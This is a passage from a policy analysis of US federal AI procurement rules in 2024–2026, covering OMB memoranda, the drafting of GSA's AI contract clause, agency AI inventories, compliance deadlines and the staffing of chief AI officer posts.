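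Rights- and safety-impacting AI followed an earlier timetable. Agencies had to identify the relevant contracts by 1 November 2024 and, by 1 December, bring them into line with the terms on testing, vendor information, 72-hour reporting and vendors' help with notices and appeals. The deadline did not require agencies to add the red-teaming and watermarking terms to existing contracts, but new contracts for these uses had to comply with the whole memorandum. These duties were in force for 123 days, minus any extension, which OMB could grant an agency for up to a year for a particular use.

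M-25-22 has no similar deadline for existing contracts. Its terms apply to an existing contract only when an agency extends it, even if the contract supports a high-impact use.

The short life of M-24-18 also limits what its replacement can show about durability. OMB withdrew the terms for general-purpose AI before most sellers had to meet them. Sellers therefore had little time to build compliance teams that they might later have defended, and hardly any practices to continue voluntarily. The episode is a test of formal and content survival, but it provides almost no evidence about behavioural survival.

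### The December 2025 memorandum

On 11 December 2025 OMB added a third memorandum, M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), which deals with large language models. It carries out Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), which sets two Unbiased AI Principles. Truth-seeking means a model should answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. Ideological neutrality means it should be nonpartisan, and developers must not deliberately build partisan judgments into its answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

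This time there was no 180-day delay. Any solicitation or order that an agency issues for a language model after the date of the memorandum must address the principles. Agencies should add the terms to existing contracts where practicable, and at the latest before extending those contracts.

Every solicitation for a language model must ask the seller for at least four things:

- an acceptable use policy, which sets out what customers may and may not do with the model
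- a model card, or a similar summary of the system or its data
- guides or tutorials for users
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles

The cards restore part of the training documentation that OMB had cut eight months earlier. An agency that wants more can ask about the instructions built into the model, its content filters, any training done abroad, and any changes made to comply with the rules of a US state or a foreign government. It can also ask about red-teaming for bias in the model's answers. This returned red-teaming to OMB's purchasing guidance, but without the weapons risks, which a developer's card might still cover under "identified risks and mitigations".

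M-26-04 also has stronger sanctions than M-25-22. Agencies should state in the contract that the relevant requirements are material to the seller's eligibility and payment, which makes it easier to end the contract for default if the seller refuses to correct a violation. According to the White House, the executive order also requires contracts to make the seller pay for removing the model if the agency ends the contract over a violation the seller failed to fix in a reasonable time. M-25-22 attaches no comparable penalty to its testing terms, so a seller faces a clearer penalty for an answer that OMB considers partisan than for a failed safety test.

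Unless OMB extends it, M-26-04 expires on 11 December 2027, 12 days before the contracting provision of the Advancing American AI Act does. M-25-22 has no expiry date of its own.

The administration mainly argues that people will increasingly rely on AI to learn and find information, and that ideology built into a model can distort its answers. The White House singles out "diversity, equity, and inclusion" as one of the most destructive of these ideologies. That choice makes the neutrality principle look partisan to its opponents, but the case for the truth-seeking principle is stronger. A benefits assistant that flags uncertain answers and refers the claimant to an official is safer than one that guesses. OMB also left room for judgment, noting that neutrality matters less for a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents, and it advised agencies not to demand sensitive technical data such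 as model weights.

Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, calls the memorandum a good starting point but argues that it lets vendors judge themselves. Agencies may rely on vendor-supplied test scores, often from benchmarks that the AI industry wrote and that developers can train their models to pass. OMB also does not specify how detailed a model card must be, so a vendor could meet the documentation requirement with a few general paragraphs. Hickok notes that xAI released Grok 4 without a system card, and that the card for Grok 4.1 does not mention bias.

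Her criticism of self-evaluation is persuasive, with one qualification. M-25-22 still applies alongside M-26-04, so agencies buying a language model must still test it as far as practicable before choosing it, and their contracts must allow independent evaluation. An agency could use that access to check for political slant, but neither memorandum requires it to. OMB also provides no common test, so two agencies could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

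Hickok also objects that complaints about a model's answers go to the vendor, which has an interest in ignoring them. OMB partly dealt with this by requiring agencies to set up their own process for staff to report violations. But the memorandum does not give a similar route to members of the public, such as a claimant who receives a slanted or false answer from the benefits assistant.

Hickok's objection about existing contracts is harder to answer. She says that most leading developers already had federal contracts when the memorandum came out, and that xAI had signed an 18-month agreement in September 2025 at 42 cents per agency. When xAI signed, OMB had already rescinded M-24-18 and the terms of M-25-22 apparently did not yet apply. The firm part of M-26-04 apparently did not cover the agreement either, because it already existed. Unless the government amends or extends it, the agreement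 could run until about March 2027 without any of the three sets of terms.

### The reporting duty on developers

For comparison, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 included a regulatory safeguard. It directed the Commerce Department to use the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence, to make developers of the most powerful models report their training plans, their protection of model weights and their red-team test results to the government. The duty applied whether or not a developer sold anything to an agency. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but it had not finalised the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

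Nothing replaced the duty after the revocation. The purchasing rules stayed in place at first because revoking the order "did not address the agency actions taken under the order", according to Brookings. OMB's two memoranda remained in force for another 73 days. On 23 January, according to Friedler and Selbst, the president told OMB to revise them within 60 days, and OMB took 70 days.

This is weaker evidence that procurement lasts longer than regulation if the comparison is limited to similar content. Both the reporting duty and M-24-18 would have given the government a frontier developer's red-team results. The president ended the reporting duty on his first day. Ten weeks later, OMB replaced M-24-18 with a memorandum that omitted the red-team provision, the safeguard most relevant to frontier developers.

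### Statute or procurement

The purchasing guidance may have survived because it concerned procurement or because Congress required it. Comparing it with the reporting duty does not show which, because the reporting duty differed in both respects. It regulated private companies directly, and no statute required the president to impose it, though the Defense Production Act allowed him to.

Differences within the memoranda are more informative, and they suggest that a statute protected a provision better than its place in a purchasing document did. OMB kept guidance on how agencies use AI, even though most of it is not about procurement. That guidance is in M-25-21, and OMB notes that the AI in Government Act "required the issuance of this memorandum". OMB dropped all the procurement terms on red-teaming, watermarking and incident reporting, which no statute specifically required. It kept the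 procurement terms on privacy and data ownership, which Congress had told it to address, and strengthened the ban on training with agency data.

Some requirements stayed even though Congress had not asked for them. The one for hidden test data probably survived because any careful buyer would want it. Agencies must also still stop using non-compliant AI, and Friedler and Selbst attribute the survival of this rule partly to agencies' need for workable instructions. Both Acts mention civil rights, but Congress left OMB discretion, which it used to cut the protections against bias.

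M-26-04 shows that procurement is also an easy channel for new demands. No statute required it, and it took less than five months to go from an executive order to mandatory terms for new agency contracts. A later president could remove those terms just as quickly. If OMB extends the memorandum beyond 2027, the president who takes office in January 2029 will inherit a purchasing rule that carries penalties.

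## How GSA's AI contract clause changed over three drafts

OMB's memoranda leave much of the wording of AI contracts to individual agencies. GSA wrote its own standard clause, GSAR 552.239-7001, and published drafts in March and June 2026 and a final version in late September, which became mandatory on 19 October. It took comments on both drafts, so the changes are a fairly good record of what sellers resisted and what they would accept.

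GSA first circulated a draft in January, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). The version that alarmed sellers came out on 6 March, after what Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) called the government's "very public breakup with Anthropic". GSA planned to add the clause to Schedule contracts within weeks through a refresh, a periodic update to the Schedule's terms. Sheppard Mullin's *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026) pointed out that this was not formal rulemaking, and sellers at first had only two weeks to comment. GSA (2026) later moved the deadline to 3 April, in a notice that promised to consider relevant comments but not to answer them formally. The clause missed that refresh, and in May Hagan's *Here’s What Contractors Need to Know About GSA Multiple Award Schedule (MAS)* (2026) reported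 that the next one would not include it either.

On 17 June GSA published a rewritten draft in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The notice, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), left open whether GSA would issue a class deviation or a formal rule. GSA held a listening session in July, received more than 75 comments by early August, and issued the final text as a class deviation on 28 September.

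| Term | March | June | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | AI capabilities in general | Language models that process government data, except in common software or for incidental use | Purchases where a language model is a material feature and handles government data |
| Foreign AI | Banned, including components | Sellers must "maximize the use of" US-controlled models | Some open models exempt from flowdown of the foreign-control terms |
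| Suppliers | Seller answers for every AI provider | Separate flowdown duties for four roles | Flowdown only to subcontractors that handle government data |
| Government data | Government owns inputs and outputs; no training on them | Same, but the seller keeps its own background data | Wider protection for the seller's and third parties' data |
| "Unbiased AI" | "Commercial efforts" to comply | Seller must ensure compliance | "Reasonable efforts" at factual accuracy |
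| Weaker guardrails | Notice within seven days | Notice within seven days | Notice within seven days |
| Violations of the clause | No general notice duty | Notice of any known violation within 72 hours | Notice of material violations within 72 hours |
| Suspension | Until the seller fixes performance issues | Until the seller fixes performance issues | At any time |
| Cost of removing the AI | Reasonable costs, no cap | Contracting officer sets a cap | Cap of 25% of the affected order |

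### The licence and the bar on refusals

In March, GSA sought an irrevocable licence to use the AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" throughout the contract. The draft would also have barred the system from refusing a request because of the seller's or developer's "discretionary policies". It would not have required sellers to retrain a model or alter its weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves.

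That exception suggests GSA was targeting the layers companies add around a model, such as usage policies, content filters and standing instructions. Suppose the benefits agency wanted its assistant to build profiles of claimants from their social media posts, and the developer's policy forbade this. If the profiling was lawful, the seller would have had to remove any filter that blocked it, but could apparently have left the model unchanged if it had learned in training to decline such requests. The March draft let the two sides revise these terms for a particular order, but only if the agency agreed.

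Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) compared the first two versions in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* and found that GSA had removed both terms by June. The new licence covered only the purposes stated in the contract and the seller's existing commercial features needed to fulfil it. A model that refuses certain requests from every customer would presumably meet that standard. Will's account of the October clause mentions neither of the March terms.

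This was the most important reversal for safeguards. The March draft would have required developers to lift some of their own limits on use as a condition of sale, so a purchasing clause can remove safeguards as well as add them. Sellers had commercial reasons to object, since many rely on AI platforms with built-in content moderation, but their objections also helped protect those limits.

The data terms in both drafts restricted human access to government data, which protects claimants' privacy but could also stop a developer from checking conversations for misuse. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a trade association whose members sell through GSA, asked in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) whether GSA meant to prohibit human review for safety and abuse. Under the October version, hosting, support, security and maintenance firms may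 access the data "only to the extent necessary" to perform the contract. That probably lets a security team investigate an attack on the benefits assistant, but it is less clear that a developer could routinely review what agency staff ask the assistant.

### Foreign AI and the supply chain

The March ban covered any AI component that a non-US entity had developed, manufactured or controlled. Read literally, it would have ruled out an American model containing one piece of foreign open-source software. By June, GSA would accept incidental foreign components, including published research, if they introduced no security risk or foreign control.

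Debate then shifted to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Their publishers may never see government data or even know that a federal contractor uses their work. The June draft still gave developers their own flowdown duties. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reported that Nvidia, Microsoft and Palantir were all worried about this. Nvidia argued that open publishers could not meet the duties, so the rule would shut their models out of government contracts. Palantir, which sells a platform that runs other companies' models, thought it irrational to hold the platform responsible for models it did not control.

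GSA largely accepted Nvidia's principle that obligations should follow the data. According to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the October flowdown covers subcontractors that handle government data and that design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor a language model processing it. A frontier developer that answers the benefits assistant's queries on its own servers therefore seems to be covered, even if a reseller holds the contract. Palantir got less of what it asked for, because the prime contractor remains responsible for implementing the clause and must use "best efforts" to vet its AI subcontractors.

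Open models got a partial exemption from the foreign-control terms. Prime contractors do not have to pass those terms down for open-source components or for "fully open" models, whose architecture, weights, code and training data are public. A model does not qualify if only its weights are public. The exemption treats openness about training as a partial substitute for control over the supplier, since outsiders can inspect the data and code.

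### The retreat from "unbiased AI"

GSA had to address the president's order against "woke AI", which OMB carried out through M-26-04. In its March draft, GSA asked sellers to make "commercial efforts" to follow the Unbiased AI Principles, and named diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma. The June draft dropped the example but required sellers to ensure compliance instead of only making efforts. Pullin and colleagues describe this as the one area where the June draft was stricter than the March draft. GSA also listed ways a seller might introduce partisan judgments, including the choice of training data and the instructions to the model.

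The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement objected that no language model can guarantee truthful answers, because all of them sometimes invent facts. It also called "neutral, nonpartisan" too subjective to test and noted that a company adapting someone else's model could be liable for bias it could not fix. These are strong objections. For example, two contracting officers could disagree about whether an answer on immigration was partisan, and the seller would have no agreed test to cite.

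By October GSA had removed the list of principles and the ban on embedding partisan judgments. Sellers must instead use "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure the model to prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and the model must acknowledge uncertainty. The benefits agency would still have grounds to complain about an assistant that confidently guesses at eligibility rules. But it is unclear what reasonable efforts at training would be for a reseller that neither designed nor trained the model.

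Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, responded to the revision with "Hallelujah" (Will, 2026). She thought the change reflected how unworkable the requirement had been, both technically and contractually. Sellers must still provide documents and testing methods tied to the principles on request, and the government may still test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said she did not know exactly what that phrase meant. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology warned that an administration with a political agenda could still read the accuracy wording broadly, but he saw less room for abuse than before.

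M-26-04 also still applies, so agencies may put back in individual orders some of what GSA took out of its standard clause.

### What the October terms would reveal about a frontier model

The government would probably learn most about a frontier model from the seven-day notice. The seller must report any material change that increases biased output, weakens safety guardrails or behavioural constraints, or makes the model less truthful or less effective. GSA kept this duty in all three versions and seems to have widened it after March by removing the phrase "impacting lawful usage", which had limited the guardrails covered. A change that made a model more likely to help criminals would then have to be reported even if it didn't affect an agency's lawful work.

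In both drafts, the notice had to describe the change, its purpose, how the company had evaluated it and any new limitations. An agency might learn, for example, that an update had made a model easier to trick into writing malware. It would not necessarily learn that a new version was much more capable, as long as the guardrails were no weaker. The June draft also required 30 days' notice before a planned model replacement, so the agency would know that a new model was coming but not what it could do. Neither duty covered models the developer had not yet supplied.

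The Coalition pointed out that companies selling someone else's model often learn about changes only if the developer publishes release notes. It wanted GSA to limit the duty to what a seller knew or could reasonably discover. The June wording already partly did this, because the seven days started when the seller identified the change. But a developer outside the flowdown rules could then keep the government uninformed by telling its resellers very little.

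The 72-hour notice covers material violations of the clause itself. Most of the clause is about data, so a seller might typically report that a company had trained a commercial model on the benefits agency's records. A seller that concealed a weakened guardrail might also have to report doing so, since missing the seven-day notice could be a material violation. A model that helped someone make a biological weapon would not obviously violate the clause. The seller first decides which violations are material, and it has an incentive to count few of them.

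The drafts set a separate 72-hour deadline for reporting security incidents, using a definition from general information-security law. The Coalition objected that this duplicated existing reporting duties and asked GSA to define incidents specific to AI. It wanted to reduce paperwork, but such a definition could also have covered failures that are not security breaches, such as a sudden rise in wrong answers about eligibility.

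The right to test gives the government more direct evidence by letting it run automated assessments for bias, truthfulness, safety and any other factors it chooses. In March, GSA specified that it would test the product as configured for government users and that sellers must supply tools for running GSA's benchmarks. Such tests could show whether the assistant gives dangerous instructions when asked, but not how the developer trained the model, what the developer's internal tests found, or how the model behaves without its filters.

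The public might not learn the results either. The March draft let GSA decide whether to share them even with the seller, and it treated GSA's benchmarks as confidential. In June, GSA agreed to disclose its methods, but only when it acted against a contractor because of a finding of bias. This secrecy makes it harder for developers to train models to pass the tests, but a poor result that stays secret may not affect a developer's other sales. Agencies may also never use the right to test that the clause gives them.

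Requiring sellers to provide documents on request would add little to what developers had already written down. In both drafts, GSA asked for "existing commercial documentation", so a seller would not have to run a new evaluation. The June draft also let sellers withhold trade secrets, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

The final version strengthened agencies' power to suspend use, even though sellers won concessions elsewhere. An agency can now suspend use without pointing to an unresolved performance problem. If the benefits agency learned that an update had weakened the assistant's guardrails, it could switch the assistant off that day and test it later. However, suspension itself produces no information, and the developer can keep selling the same model to everyone else.

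If an agency ends a contract for cause, the seller may owe decommissioning costs for removing its AI, capped at 25% of the affected task or delivery order (the individual purchase, not the whole contract). On a $2 million order, the seller would owe at most $500,000. The cap makes the penalty trivial at the promotional prices some developers have offered. On an order at the 42 cents per agency that xAI agreed to in 2025, xAI would owe at most about 10 cents. The penalty began as a remedy for political bias. In the March and June drafts, a seller owed these costs only if the agency ended the contract over the Unbiased AI Principles, so a seller that hid a safety problem would have owed nothing under this term.

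### Which requests GSA granted

GSA did not publish a line-by-line comparison of the versions, so the best evidence that commenters influenced the clause is how closely the October text matches what they asked for.

| Request | Who made it | Result in October |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the rule | Palantir | Refused |
| Make obligations follow government data | Nvidia | Granted |
| Replace the absolute duty of truthfulness with reasonable efforts | Coalition | Granted |
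| Set a standard cap on decommissioning costs | Coalition | Granted |
| Protect material a seller develops independently during the contract | Coalition | Granted |
| Exempt contractors' internal use of AI | Coalition | Mostly granted |
| Limit the 72-hour notice to risks to government data | Coalition | Partly granted, through the word "material" |
| Exempt AI features in commercial software | Coalition | Refused where the AI is a material feature |
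| Let commercial terms prevail except on data security | Coalition | Refused |
| Adopt a test for which usage records count as government data | Tillipman | Largely granted |

Tillipman's influence is the easiest to trace. At the July session, she proposed asking whether a record is tied to government use, whether it reveals how the government operates, and whether many records together could reveal this even if no single one does. GSA's new definition of "government usage context" covers nearly the same points. Thousands of queries to the benefits assistant about one type of fraud might meet the definition, because together they could reveal what investigators were looking for.

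Other changes had several possible sources. Civil-liberties groups and trade associations both opposed the "unbiased AI" terms, for different reasons, and either might have persuaded GSA to change them. The Professional Services Council (PSC 2026), another trade association, welcomed the narrower licence in June but asked for a phased timetable. GSA made the clause mandatory three weeks after issuing it.

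Sellers were most successful at resisting promises about things they could not control, such as the truth of every answer or the conduct of a distant supplier. They also protected their own intellectual property. GSA kept the rights it could exercise itself, which were to test a model and to stop using it. It also kept its rule that the clause overrides conflicting commercial terms. The Coalition wanted a narrower duty to report weakened guardrails but did not ask GSA to delete it. This suggests that notice and testing are more realistic demands than guarantees of good behaviour.

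The evidence is weaker for frontier developers, because most of the detailed objections came from companies that resell, host or build on models. Google and OpenAI signed a July letter with more than 230 companies, but it was about protecting open-weight models. The Coalition also proposed that GSA negotiate terms directly with frontier companies and publish a list of those that accepted. This would have given the government a direct relationship with developers, which it often lacks. Under the October clause, the prime contractor still has to secure the developers' cooperation.

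The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, said in October that several parts of the clause could still discourage technology companies from selling to the government. During the summer, companies had warned that they might pursue government contracts outside GSA, where the clause would not apply.

### How secure the clause is

The clause is fairly easy to reverse because it is a class deviation. GSA added it by updating *RGO-2026-01* (2026), a memorandum that tracks the agency's deviations in an attached table, and could probably replace or remove the wording in the same way. GSA plans a formal rulemaking with another public comment period, but as of early October it had not announced dates. If the rulemaking finishes before January 2029, a new administration could no longer remove the clause just by withdrawing the deviation.

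A formal rule might also attract a legal challenge. The March draft covered Schedule contracts, but GSA extended the June version to all the contracts it administers. The law firm Alston & Bird lists the Schedule, governmentwide acquisition contracts and OASIS+, a GSA programme for buying services, among the intended uses. Palantir argued that GSA has no independent authority to issue a governmentwide rule. GSA went ahead, but a company could make the same argument in court.

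New GSA contracts that meet the clause's conditions should have included it since 19 October. Existing Schedule contracts were to receive it through Refresh 34, which GSA had scheduled for 6 November after the clause missed two earlier refreshes. Whether GSA kept to that date is unconfirmed. Even if it did, many contracts may still have lacked the clause in early December. GSA changes Schedule contracts through a mass modification, an amendment it offers to all sellers at once. The law firm Bradley (2026) says sellers have 60 days to negotiate before accepting, and a seller that does not accept risks losing its contract. If that period began on 6 November, it would end on 5 January 2027.

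Mass modification also makes the clause less durable, because a later administration could offer to remove it from all those contracts at once, and most sellers would have little reason to refuse.

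## Whether agencies carry out the requirements

GSA's clause is too new for anyone to know whether agencies will use the rights it gives them. OMB's memoranda have a longer record of inventories, plans and audits, which show what agencies filed and when but usually don't show whether a safeguard worked. Interviews with public buyers show how a requirement can fail to reach a contract, but not how often this happens.

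### What the inventories show

OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) asked agencies to list widely used commercial AI alongside their yearly inventories of AI uses, which can range from planned pilots to retired systems. After a 43-day government shutdown, the administration moved the publication deadline from 2 December 2025 to 28 January 2026.

Agencies outside defence and intelligence reported 3,611 AI uses. ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption* called this more than double the previous total. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* gave a lower growth rate, presumably because it used a different figure for 2024. Some of the growth is only fuller reporting. NASA's count rose from 18 to 425, mostly because it began to list research projects.

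GovExec (2026) counted 445 high-impact uses, including 215 at Veterans Affairs. The 445 are about 12% of all uses, compared with roughly 16% for the two risk categories in the 2024 inventory. Part of the drop comes from NASA, which added hundreds of research uses and has only one high-impact use. Without NASA, the share would be about 14%.

Agencies put another 110 uses, one for every four high-impact uses, into a new category for systems that OMB presumes are high-impact but the agency decided are not. Many agencies gave the reason that the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision. Valerie Wirtschafter, a Brookings researcher, told FedScoop that this test is "extremely narrow". Friedler would ask instead whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all. If the benefits agency's assistant recommended a decision and an official signed it, the agency could argue that the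 official's judgment was the principal basis, even if the official nearly always accepted its recommendations.

The government's personnel office has encouraged similar readings. In August 2026 it advised that AI used to help evaluate job applicants probably falls outside the high-impact category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026).

### The April 2026 deadline

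Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to apply the minimum practices to high-impact AI or stop using it. FedScoop reported that their compliance plans had described some preparation, including an impact assessment form at Labor, a risk management framework at Homeland Security, and a working group on high-impact AI at Energy. For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done.

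| Agency | Position in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in the compliance fields for 90 high-impact uses in operation; retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage |
| Labor | Reported that its one high-impact use complied and that it had paused or ended any that did not |
| NASA | Reported safeguards for its one high-impact use, but had not finished monitoring plans or an independent review |
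| State | Retired one pilot; recorded no appeal process for its other two high-impact uses |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Relabelled one use as not high-impact; had not met every requirement for another |
| Energy | Relabelled both of its high-impact uses in operation |
| GSA | Published an inventory without risk levels |
| Homeland Security, Justice, Health, Commerce, Transportation | Posted no updated inventory |

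Agencies seem to have taken some systems out of service because of the deadline. This is the best evidence that the memorandum changes what agencies do, but it is limited because they may have wanted to retire some of these systems anyway. There appears to be no published count of how many high-impact uses across the government comply with every practice. NASA filled in its fields to report unfinished work, so a completed field does not prove compliance.

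Agencies could also meet the deadline by relabelling their systems. The two uses that the Department of Energy relabelled were versions of Microsoft's Copilot at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The new label may well be right, because an office assistant is not obviously the basis for decisions about anyone's rights. But relabelling a system exempts it from the practices whether or not the new label is correct.

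The reporters found hardly any waivers, and the one they described was for a document search tool at Los Alamos that Energy had already classed as not high-impact. Waivers may be rare because an agency that can relabel a system has little reason to ask its CAIO for a waiver that it must report to OMB.

Homeland Security and Justice reported the most high-impact uses after Veterans Affairs, so their silence matters more than smaller agencies' silence. A partial shutdown had limited Homeland Security's work for more than 50 days, but agencies had known the date for a year. Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology noted that agencies had in effect known for longer, because the 2024 memorandum contained similar practices.

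Homeland Security updated its inventory on 12 June, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026). One entry covers Mobile Fortify, an app that immigration agents use to identify people from their faces or fingerprints. The department answered the question about monitoring for harm to civil rights with "Yes, sufficient monitoring protocols have been established", but gave no results. According to the entry, the immigration agency does not own, train, test or evaluate the matching models, which another part of the department operates. GAO had found in February that the department's January inventory contained the required information, so an inventory can be complete and still include little about performance.

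### What auditors found behind the forms

An inspector general examined the Small Business Administration's (SBA's) AI work directly, which provides a check on the inventories. SBA posted its first inventory in March 2026, two months late, and identified no high-impact uses. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a May review of AI in small business programmes, found that SBA had not consistently reported its AI uses as required.

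In September the inspector general reported much larger gaps, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). SBA had no finished AI strategy, no policy on generative AI and no process for identifying high-impact uses, and its AI governance board had never met. The inventory also left out a pilot to detect fraud in pandemic loans. SBA had signed a $300,000 contract with Palantir in January for a fraud prevention pilot and announced in July that it was expanding the work.

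The inspector general thought the loan pilot was high-impact. SBA's managers disagreed, although the model might flag borrowers' loans as fraudulent. SBA accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations, including one to improve how it classifies AI uses. But the pilot did not appear in the inventory at all. Homeland Security's inspector general had earlier found that the department left 66 uses on its internal list out of its public one, without a formal justification.

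Some public records have also become less detailed. Friedler told FedScoop that Veterans Affairs had explained in 2024 how it protected veterans from inappropriate uses, but published less in its 2025 inventory. She acknowledged that the department might still be taking the same care.

### From memorandum to solicitation

OMB's memorandum on "unbiased" AI, M-26-04, took effect immediately in December 2025, but agencies still had to turn it into wording for solicitations. The Energy Department issued its instructions, Acquisition Letter 2026-05, on 8 May 2026. The Pentagon issued its own on 20 October, more than ten months after the memorandum and less than 14 months before the memorandum is due to expire.

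The table shows how Energy divides the work.

| Stage | Who acts | What the letter requires or recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Contracting officer | Record whether the purchase includes AI |
| Before the solicitation | Office that wants the product, with the CAIO and the chief information officer's staff | Assess the system and rate its impact as low, moderate or high |
| Solicitation | Contracting officer | Insert the department's clause and ask for the seller's evidence |
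| Before award, if high-impact | CAIO, lawyers and cybersecurity staff, plus a privacy officer where relevant | Review the purchase; the CAIO must agree in writing |
| Before use | Not specified | Test accuracy, bias, security and robustness |
| Every year | Seller | Check again that the system meets the clause |

The solicitation should state the intended use and the minimum accuracy. It should require sellers to submit a plan for testing and reducing bias, documentation of the model and its data, security details, and procedures for giving notice of updates. The clause itself is mandatory for language models. If a seller breaks it and does not fix the problem, the department can withhold payment, suspend features, record the failure in the seller's performance history or end the contract.

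M-25-21 requires an assessment only before an agency uses the AI, but the Department of Energy normally wants it done before issuing the solicitation. That is early enough to be useful, because sellers are still competing and have a reason to cooperate.

The letter is less clear about who checks the seller's answers. The CAIO and the lawyers approve high-impact purchases, but the letter does not make anyone responsible for judging whether a seller's bias tests are any good. It does not require their approval for low- and moderate-impact systems. After the award, the seller evaluates its own system every year and gives the contracting officer a summary on request. The department can arrange independent tests, but a contracting officer could comply with the letter by collecting documents that nobody with technical knowledge reads.

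Energy also restored some of the 2024 safeguards that OMB had dropped in 2025, through a letter that implements an order against "woke AI". Its clause requires sellers to test for demographic bias as well as political bias. On request, they must describe the red-teaming they did before release, including any that wasn't about bias. They must also give advance notice of changes to safety policies that could affect the model's answers. The clause applies to subcontractors at every tier, so it reaches further than GSA's October clause. However, the department can cancel the letter at any time, and frontier developers may not agree to all of these terms.

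The letter also has an exception for management and operating contracts, under which companies and universities run most of the national laboratories. Oak Ridge and Los Alamos, where Energy reported its Copilot uses and its waiver, are both run this way. Energy has promised further guidance.

*Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes the templates that the Pentagon chose over a fixed clause. The office that wants the product uses one template to choose how much transparency to require, and contracting officers adapt the others for the solicitation and the contract. Compliance with the principles is mandatory, but each part of the department can adjust the wording to the risk. According to the guidance, sellers closer to the original developer will generally have more information. A reseller might therefore satisfy the Pentagon with a less detailed answer than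 the developer could have given.

### Who is left to do the work

Energy's process depends on its CAIO, and it is unclear who that is. GovCIO Media's *Who's in Charge of AI and SI at Top Federal Agencies* covered 25 agencies and parts of agencies as of 19 October 2026. It marked the post as "unknown" at six of them, including Energy, and listed acting officials at another seven. Only the Agriculture Department and GSA clearly had the same CAIO as in 2023.

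Several of the gaps are at agencies that use the riskiest systems. Of the four agencies with the most high-impact uses, Veterans Affairs has an acting chief AI officer, and GovCIO Media lists the post as "unknown" at Justice, Homeland Security and Energy. Those three posts may be filled, since GovCIO Media relied partly on agency websites and LinkedIn profiles, and Energy does have a deputy chief AI officer. The Social Security Administration lost its head of technology and AI in October.

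In September 2026 the president ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", so the chief AI officers at the Treasury and the Federal Trade Commission are now called chief SI officers. At both Commerce and Labor, the chief AI officer is also the chief information officer. Combining the jobs probably gives the officer more staff and influence over spending, but it also makes one person responsible for both promoting AI and deciding whether it is safe enough to use.

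Still, the CAIO role involves actual work. The CAIO Council continues under the federal chief information officer, according to its *Leadership & Members* page, and agencies still publish plans and inventories. Stable leadership also doesn't reliably indicate how much of this work an agency does. Veterans Affairs, which now has an acting CAIO, published one of the fullest sets of records in April, while GSA, which has had the same CAIO for nearly three years, published an inventory without risk levels. The CAIO offices seem to still function in some agencies but barely do in others.

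The Pentagon's office for responsible AI exists more in name than in practice. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that the office had filled three of its 10 authorised positions by February 2026. The department was then reporting 378 AI uses. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 review of the Pentagon's approach, noted that in August 2025 the department had also moved the chief AI office down a level, so that it no longer reported directly to the deputy secretary. Several of the chief AI office's senior staff had left earlier in 2025, according to DefenseScoop.

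The term "Responsible AI" is still used, but its meaning has changed as well. It now includes removing some of the limits that developers set. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy calls for models without usage policies that might limit lawful military use.

Buyers elsewhere have more work, as the number of federal AI contracts rose from 472 in 2022 to 961 in 2024 and 1,743 in 2026, according to Brookings' *From governance to execution in federal AI policy*. Meanwhile, agencies cut staff during 2025 by encouraging people to resign or retire, laying off others, dismissing probationary employees and restricting hiring, according to GAO's *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026). The number of contracting officers lost is harder to establish. In March 2025, GSA also closed 18F, an in-house team that helped other agencies build and buy software.

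In *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*, Will (2026) reports that an Agriculture Department IT official said the department could not sustain human review of AI with its reduced staff. Human oversight is one of OMB's minimum practices for high-impact AI. One official's remark cannot show how widespread the problem is, but it shows how a safeguard can lapse even if no one repeals it.

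### What public buyers report

There is still little research on the people who buy AI for governments. For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2025), Johnson, Silva and colleagues interviewed 19 employees of seven cities between December 2023 and June 2024, and read the cities' purchasing handbooks and contract templates. Most interviewees worked in technology departments. The researchers found participants through professional contacts, and the sample leans towards large cities.

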